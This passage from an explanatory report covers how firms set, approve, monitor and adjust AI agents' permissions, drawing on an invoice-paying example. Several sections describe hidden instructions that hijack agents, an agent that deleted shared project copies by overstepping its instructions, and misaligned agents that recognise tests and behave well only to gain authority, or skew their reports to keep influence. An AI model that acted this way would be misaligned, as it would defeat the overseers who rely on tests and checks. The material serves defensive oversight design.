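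The name of a setting can also mislead. Codex's "Full Access" mainly removes the need for a reviewer's agreement, though its name suggests that it lets the agent do many more things. Chen and colleagues found that it raised the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599, but raised the share that the agent could bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

Many organisations have been removing such reviewers. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier. Removing an approver helped in Punjab, where somebody could check the prices afterwards, but only 49% of the respondents said they could see and audit everything an agent does. Asked for their two main controls on AI, a quarter chose defining what an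 agent may do, fewer than chose any other control. The respondents were describing their own organisations, and Zorz's commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, a security vendor, but the answers suggest that many firms have widened their agents' authority before writing down its limits.

### Fixed permissions or permissions that widen with the task

The invoice agent does one job, so head office can write a fixed list of permissions, test it and know what the agent will be able to do next month. A fixed list also protects against false requests. If an agent could get more access by explaining why it needed it, head office would be relying on a claim it couldn't verify, and that claim might have come from a hidden instruction in an invoice.

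A fixed list works less well for a general assistant. Suppose the assistant does ten kinds of task, and each needs three permissions that the others don't. A fixed list would have to include all 30, so the assistant would always hold 27 more than its current task required. A shorter list would stop it from finishing some of its work. Bucci and Lu add that an agent based on a language model works out its approach as it goes, so nobody can foresee every permission it will need.

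Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise that they call *elastic least privilege*. The agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more access for a limited time, within a range its owner has set. Certain combinations stay forbidden. Borrowed access uses up a budget, which refills slowly, and when the budget runs out the agent goes back to its baseline. Apart from a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

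s × (w₁ + w₂ + …), where s = 1/(1 − φ).

Each w is the power of one borrowed permission, such as 1 for reading and 3 for writing. φ (phi) is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. Under the Agents Rule of Two, s is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two. The agent can't get the third.

In the paper's illustration, a coding agent that has read strangers' comments has to repair a public project. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public project would also let the agent send information out, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes and then reads and writes for six more uses 93 units, including the surcharge, compared with 240 if it takes both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

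In a second task, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private projects before its budget runs out, but the forbidden combination stops it from publishing anything. The budget limits how much the agent can see and for how long. It can't prevent a leak that takes a few seconds, so the owner still has to forbid the worst outcomes outright.

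These numbers come from a short simulation with settings that Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. They don't yet know whether agents would respond to the prices. The pointless paperwork in Ambrus and Egorov's model works because people dislike filling in forms, but an AI agent has no such reason to save its budget unless somebody trains or instructs it to. The scheme also fails if the agent finds a password that the budget doesn't cover, and a hijacked agent could use up the whole budget and delay legitimate work.

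When a firm is unsure which approach to use, it seems safer to start with a narrow list and widen it. The Illumio executive whom Zorz quotes says that firms often plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand the agent better, but rarely do. A firm can also use the two approaches for different actions of the same agent. In the invoice example, the agent can get access to one supplier's contract for an hour when the figures don't match. Its spending limit should stay at $1,500 however urgent an invoice looks, because a fraudster would make a false invoice look urgent too.

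## Approving an AI agent's actions and changing its authority

The invoice agent can pay small matching invoices by itself, but it needs approval for larger payments and for new suppliers. Either a person or software can approve each action. A person can also approve the agent's whole plan once and let it carry out the steps.

### Approval by a person

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command on their computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). This figure doesn't show whether users read the requests, because most commands are harmless and even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

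Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Engineers call this decline *approval fatigue*.

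If one action in 1,000 would do $10,000 of harm, the expected loss is $10 per action. Asking the user to approve an action then prevents an average of $1.70 of harm early in the session, when users catch 17% of dangerous actions, and $0.50 later, when they catch 5%. If each review costs $0.75 of the user's time, asking is worthwhile only while users catch more than 7.5% of dangerous actions, which in this example is true early in the session but not later.

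The firm could ask for approval less often. If software narrowed 1,000 actions to the 20 riskiest, and the harmful one was still among them, the expected loss from approving any one of the 20 would be $500. Even a tired user who caught only 5% of harmful actions would then save $25 per request on average, and he would be less tired after 20 requests than after 1,000.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the study to explain why it was making an automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than a real user would. They also knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, which may have made them more careful. The exact percentages probably don't apply to a clerk who approves payments, but the decline over a session seems likely to.

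Many users had already stopped reviewing commands, so without an automated check their commands would often have run unchecked. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off all approval requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off.

### Approval by an automated check

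Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check by a separate AI model, which examines an action before it happens. The agent may read files and edit the project it is working on without a check, because the user can review the edits later. For most other actions, a quick first pass flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second pass reconsiders the flagged actions. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own approval. After a refusal, the agent has to find another way, but three refusals in a row or 20 in a session send the case to a person.

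The check blocked 89% of the commands that testers saw, including 800 that a tester approved. Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed.

These figures also suggest how much human review would add to the check. The check let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5%. In the example above, having a person review every action that passed the check would save about six cents per action, but each review costs $0.75. If the harm were $10 million instead of $10,000, the same review would save about $57. This fits Anthropic's advice that users should still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

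An earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. In one such incident, an agent deleted shared copies of a project after misreading an instruction. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later. An independent test published in April 2026 found a higher miss rate.

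In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. Whether a user has agreed is harder to judge than whether a command is dangerous, and people could get it wrong too. The 89% from the later study may therefore be too optimistic for cases where the agent goes too far while trying to help, because that study used clearly dangerous commands.

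How strict a check should be depends on how common harmful actions are. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second pass cut unnecessary refusals to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised misses to 17% of overreaching ones. If one action in 1,000 would do $10,000 of harm, the first pass alone prevents about $1,040 more harm per 1,000 actions than both passes together, but causes about 81 more unnecessary refusals. It is therefore the better choice if each unnecessary refusal costs less than about $13. If only one action in 100,000 were harmful, it would be the better choice only if each unnecessary refusal cost less than about 13 cents.

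Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and an AI model judged the harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, tested the check on artificial attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check.

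In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded with the check on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection in that test.

### Approval of the plan

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of the requests for single actions. The higher rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more danger. A user may reject a safe plan because he prefers another design or has changed his mind about what he wants, and nobody planted a dangerous plan to see how many people would notice it.

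Reviewing plans is still useful. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* raises the problem of an agent whose steps are each permissible but together lead to an outcome nobody authorised. A person who approves the steps one at a time might not foresee that outcome.

The invoice agent could send a manager one page each morning: "Pay 180 matching invoices for a total of $21,000, hold six that don't match, and ask two suppliers for missing order numbers." The manager would notice if the total were three times the usual amount, which she couldn't tell from any single invoice. But she couldn't tell from the page that invoice 112 is false. The agent might also depart from a sensible plan she had approved when a system fails.

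Plan review and automated checks therefore work well together. The manager approves the purpose, the recipients and the total, and software refuses any payment that isn't in the plan. To do anything else, the agent has to submit a new plan. The manager does one careful review a day instead of 180 quick ones.

People can also start approving plans out of habit, and a high approval rate wouldn't reveal it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) proposes a different test, in which someone who took no part in the task reads only the agent's record and predicts whether a stated change to the task would change the agent's choice. The tester then runs the agent again with that change. For example, if the record says that the agent held an invoice because the delivery was 20 books short, a reader should be able to predict that the agent would pay once those books arrived. If it still holds the invoice,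 the recorded reason was at most part of the real one. The paper leaves open how often agents would fail this test.

### Approvers who choose how much to check

The calculations so far treat the catch rate as fixed, but it also depends on how hard the approver chooses to look. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task himself, give it to an AI system, or give it to the system and check the result. He makes the effort, but the firm bears most of the loss from a mistake.

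With the paper's illustrative values, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. A right answer instead of a wrong one is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the firm, and the firm bears 30% of the cost of his effort. Suppose doing the task costs him 1 and he is so bad at spotting the system's mistakes that checking isn't worth his time. Delegating would save him 1 but lose him 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 through extra mistakes, so he does the task himself.

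Now the firm buys a better AI system that is right 70% of the time. The worker loses only 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 through extra mistakes if he delegates, so he hands over the task and doesn't check it. The firm loses 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 through extra mistakes and gets back 0.3 from the worker's lower effort, so buying the better system leaves it 1 worse off per task.

The worker in this model switches to delegating all at once, because if delegating one task is worthwhile for him, delegating every similar task is too. A firm that watched for a gradual rise in his error rate would get no warning. Better checking skills can also lower the quality of the work, because they may lead a worker to start delegating before he can check well enough to match what he would have produced himself.

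Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 cases completely right alone and 15 with AI assistance, which cut the time taken by about a third. The AI system alone got 14 right. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a test. But the pattern matches what the model predicts when someone saves effort and catches few of the system's mistakes.

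Their most useful remedy is to reward workers for the checking itself, if the firm can observe it. In the model, this makes more workers check and shrinks the range in which AI makes the firm worse off. But if the firm rewarded clerks for how long each request stayed open on the screen, they could leave requests open while they did something else. A better measure is whether they catch planted errors, such as an order with an extra zero.

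### How users give agents more freedom

Users seem to give AI agents more freedom mainly as they get used to them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic's suggested explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step but keep watching and intervene when something goes wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) names auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering as the key practices for overseeing agents. Experienced users appear to be moving towards monitoring and steering.

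The data also have less reassuring explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent from the start, while more cautious users gave up early. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may just be due to people finding the setting to change it. The study doesn't show whether the interruptions came in time or prevented any harm.

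Most of these users write software, and can run the code to see whether it works. Across the other products that firms build on Anthropic's models, people took part in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is harder when a task has more steps, but the lower rate means that people are least involved where they would find it hardest to reconstruct what went wrong. These percentages are upper estimates, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a person when none was involved.

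Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking for clarification is a form of escalation, though the study can't show that the agent asked at the right moments.

### Adjusting authority to the agent's record

A firm needs a record of what an agent would have done by itself if it wants to base wider authority on more than familiarity. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) distinguishes the success rate of an agent's work before correction from the rate after correction, and argues that only the first should count when a firm decides how much authority to give. If an agent gets 90% of claims right and a clerk corrects four-fifths of its mistakes, 98% of the decisions that reach customers are correct. If a manager removed the clerk because of that 98%, the figure would drop to 90%.

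Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes changing an agent's influence continuously instead of switching approval on and off. The firm blends the agent's recommendation with one from an established method that it has tested separately:

final decision = α × (agent's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (established method's recommendation).

The weight on the agent's suggestion, α (alpha), runs from 0 to 1. If the refund agent suggests $100, the firm's old rule gives $60 and α is 0.25, the customer gets $70. The firm can raise α as the agent's record improves, and can lower it again without shutting the agent down.

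To set the weight, the firm estimates how likely different conditions are and updates those estimates by Bayes' rule, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 90% chance of an ordinary week and a 10% chance of a wave of fraud. The agent's reading of this week's messages gives 30% and 70%. Multiplying each pair gives 0.27 and 0.07, and rescaling them to add up to one gives 79% and 21%. The chance of a fraud wave has roughly doubled, but an ordinary week is still more likely.

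Dixon then calculates a measure called *Belief-at-Risk*, which reflects how unsure the firm is about conditions, how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and how costly the possible conditions would be. The policy subtracts a penalty equal to this measure times α, so uncertainty counts against a decision only to the extent that the agent influences it. The agent's stated confidence is only one input. Its past accuracy also matters, because an agent can be confident but unreliable.

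Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulations. Dixon's policy did best when the AI system was fragile, improving or good. When the system was consistently poor, a rule that quickly fell back on the established method did better. The comparison somewhat favours Dixon's policy, because he scored every policy on the objective that his is designed to maximise.

The approach has two other weaknesses. First, the evidence about current conditions comes partly from the agent whose authority is in question, so the agent could help keep its influence by always reporting an ordinary week. A firm would need some evidence from elsewhere, such as complaints or bank records. Second, many decisions can't be blended in the way that a refund can be set at $70 instead of $100. The invoice agent, for example, either adds a supplier or doesn't. For such decisions, the firm could instead vary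 which cases the agent decides or how large they may be.

### Tests that an agent can't tell from real work

An agent's record is good evidence only if the agent will keep behaving the same way. A misaligned agent might behave well during a trial to get more authority afterwards. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a centre that hides from the agent which tasks are tests. The centre can do this with an AI system because it can run many copies or reset the system's memory between tasks. Economists say an agent that forgets what it has already done has *imperfect recall*.

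In their model, an aligned agent always acts well. A misaligned agent gets R if the centre puts it to real work and it acts badly, −1 if it does real work and acts well, and 0 if it never gets real work. Since it can't tell one task from another, it has to choose a single probability, g, of acting well in all of them. Suppose the centre gives it N tests and uses it only if it acts well in every one. Its expected payoff is

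gᴺ × (R − (R + 1)g),

which is highest at g = NR/((N + 1)(R + 1)).

With R = 1 and one test, the misaligned agent acts well, and so passes, a quarter of the time. With five tests, it acts well 42% of the time but passes all five only 1.3% of the time. To pass more often, it would also have to act well more often in the real work, which it dislikes. Chen and colleagues call this *screening*.

An agent with more to gain from real work behaves better. If R is 9 and there are five tests, the agent acts well in 75% of tasks. It passes all five tests about 24% of the time, and an agent that passes still acts well in three-quarters of its real tasks. Chen and colleagues call this effect *disciplining*. If the centre gains enough from good actions, a disciplined but misaligned agent can be better than having no agent.

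The centre can screen agents in this way without commitment, but it needs commitment to discipline them as effectively as possible. An agent with a normal memory is harder to test. The centre could keep it uncertain by drawing the number of tests at random, but it would have to promise to sometimes use the agent before testing it enough to know its type. The tests are useless unless that promise is credible.

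The obvious objection is that the agent may be able to tell a test from real work. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works out how much this matters in an example where a company gives a programming agent 1,000 tests, then uses it 10,000 times if it never writes insecure code in a test.

If a misaligned agent simply wrote insecure code 1% of the time, it would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing. A strategic agent that can't recognise tests, and gains nothing from secure code, would write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It would pass about 37% of the time and, if it passed, write about ten insecure programs in the 10,000 uses that follow. An agent that always recognises a test would pass every time and could then write insecure code in all 10,000 uses.

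Partial knowledge can be almost as bad. Suppose the agent sometimes sees a sign that could appear only in real work, such as a reply from a customer it has just paid. Its best strategy may be to act well until it sees that sign. It would then pass every test, so adding more tests wouldn't help. When the clues are suggestive but not conclusive, Chen and colleagues find that enough tests still expose a misaligned agent.

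Kovařík and colleagues report that Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, correctly identified one test as a test, and they expected models to get better at this. A firm can make tests more realistic by replaying real claims from last year, but an old date or a missing reply may reveal the test. The firm should also check a random sample of the agent's real decisions, because the agent can't escape those checks by recognising real work. These checks happen after the agent has acted, so they suit refunds better than deletions. Both tests and later checks catch only the harm that somebody recognises as harm, and a misaligned agent could prefer mistakes that look honest.

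Fudenberg and Liang describe their method as a complement to such tests. Restricting what an agent knows and may do limits the damage it can cause, even if it passes every test.

### When to widen or withdraw authority

A firm can decide in advance what evidence will change an agent's authority, so that the decision doesn't depend on how familiar the agent has become or on one recent bad week. For example, the chain could raise the invoice agent's limit from $1,500 to $6,000 once the agent's error rate fell to one in 400. The chain can measure that rate without a separate trial, because clerks already review the larger invoices. It only has to record what the agent proposed before the clerks corrected it.

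If clerks caught every mistake, the chain would need about 1,200 invoices in a row without a mistake to rule out an error rate of one in 400 or worse with 95% confidence. Since clerks catch only four mistakes out of five, it needs about 1,500. These should be invoices between $1,500 and $6,000, because a good record on small bills from familiar publishers is weak evidence about larger ones.

| What the chain observes | What it should do | Reason |
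|---|---|---|
| 1,500 reviewed invoices between $1,500 and $6,000 without a caught mistake | Raise the limit to $6,000 and keep checking a random sample. | The agent's own work has been good enough on the invoices it would now pay alone. |
| Eight mistakes in 300 carefully checked small invoices | Return those payments to clerks until somebody finds the cause. | At the agent's usual rate of one mistake in 100, this would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. |
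| One attempt to change a supplier's bank account | Stop all payments at once. | The job never requires this, so the likely explanations are a hijacked agent or a serious fault. |
| A new version of the AI model | Go back to the $1,500 limit until the new version has a record. | The old record belongs to a different system. |
| Clerks approve most of the errors that head office plants | Send them fewer cases, and hold back risky payments until they catch more. | The approval step no longer protects the chain, however good the agent's record looks. |

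The chain should require much less evidence to withdraw authority than to widen it, because waiting too long to raise the limit wastes some clerks' time, while waiting too long to stop a hijacked agent can lose the chain $30,000 a day, the most the agent may spend. Withdrawal can be temporary and partial. After the eight mistakes, the agent can go on drafting payments for clerks to approve, which also builds the record that the chain needs before it restores the permission.

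*Dynamic Test Design* (2026) models an agent on probation whom the centre may hire, fire or keep testing at any moment, with a cost for each extra period of testing. For the chain, this cost is mostly clerks' time, so a longer probation makes sense for a permission that would save them a lot of work, but little sense for one the agent would seldom use.

Some permissions are too dangerous for an agent to earn through a good record. If even one false change of bank account in 10,000 would be unacceptable, the chain would need about 30,000 changes without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the agent's error rate is below that, and it may not make that many while it uses the agent. It should keep the ban on the agent changing bank accounts even if the agent has paid every invoice correctly for years.
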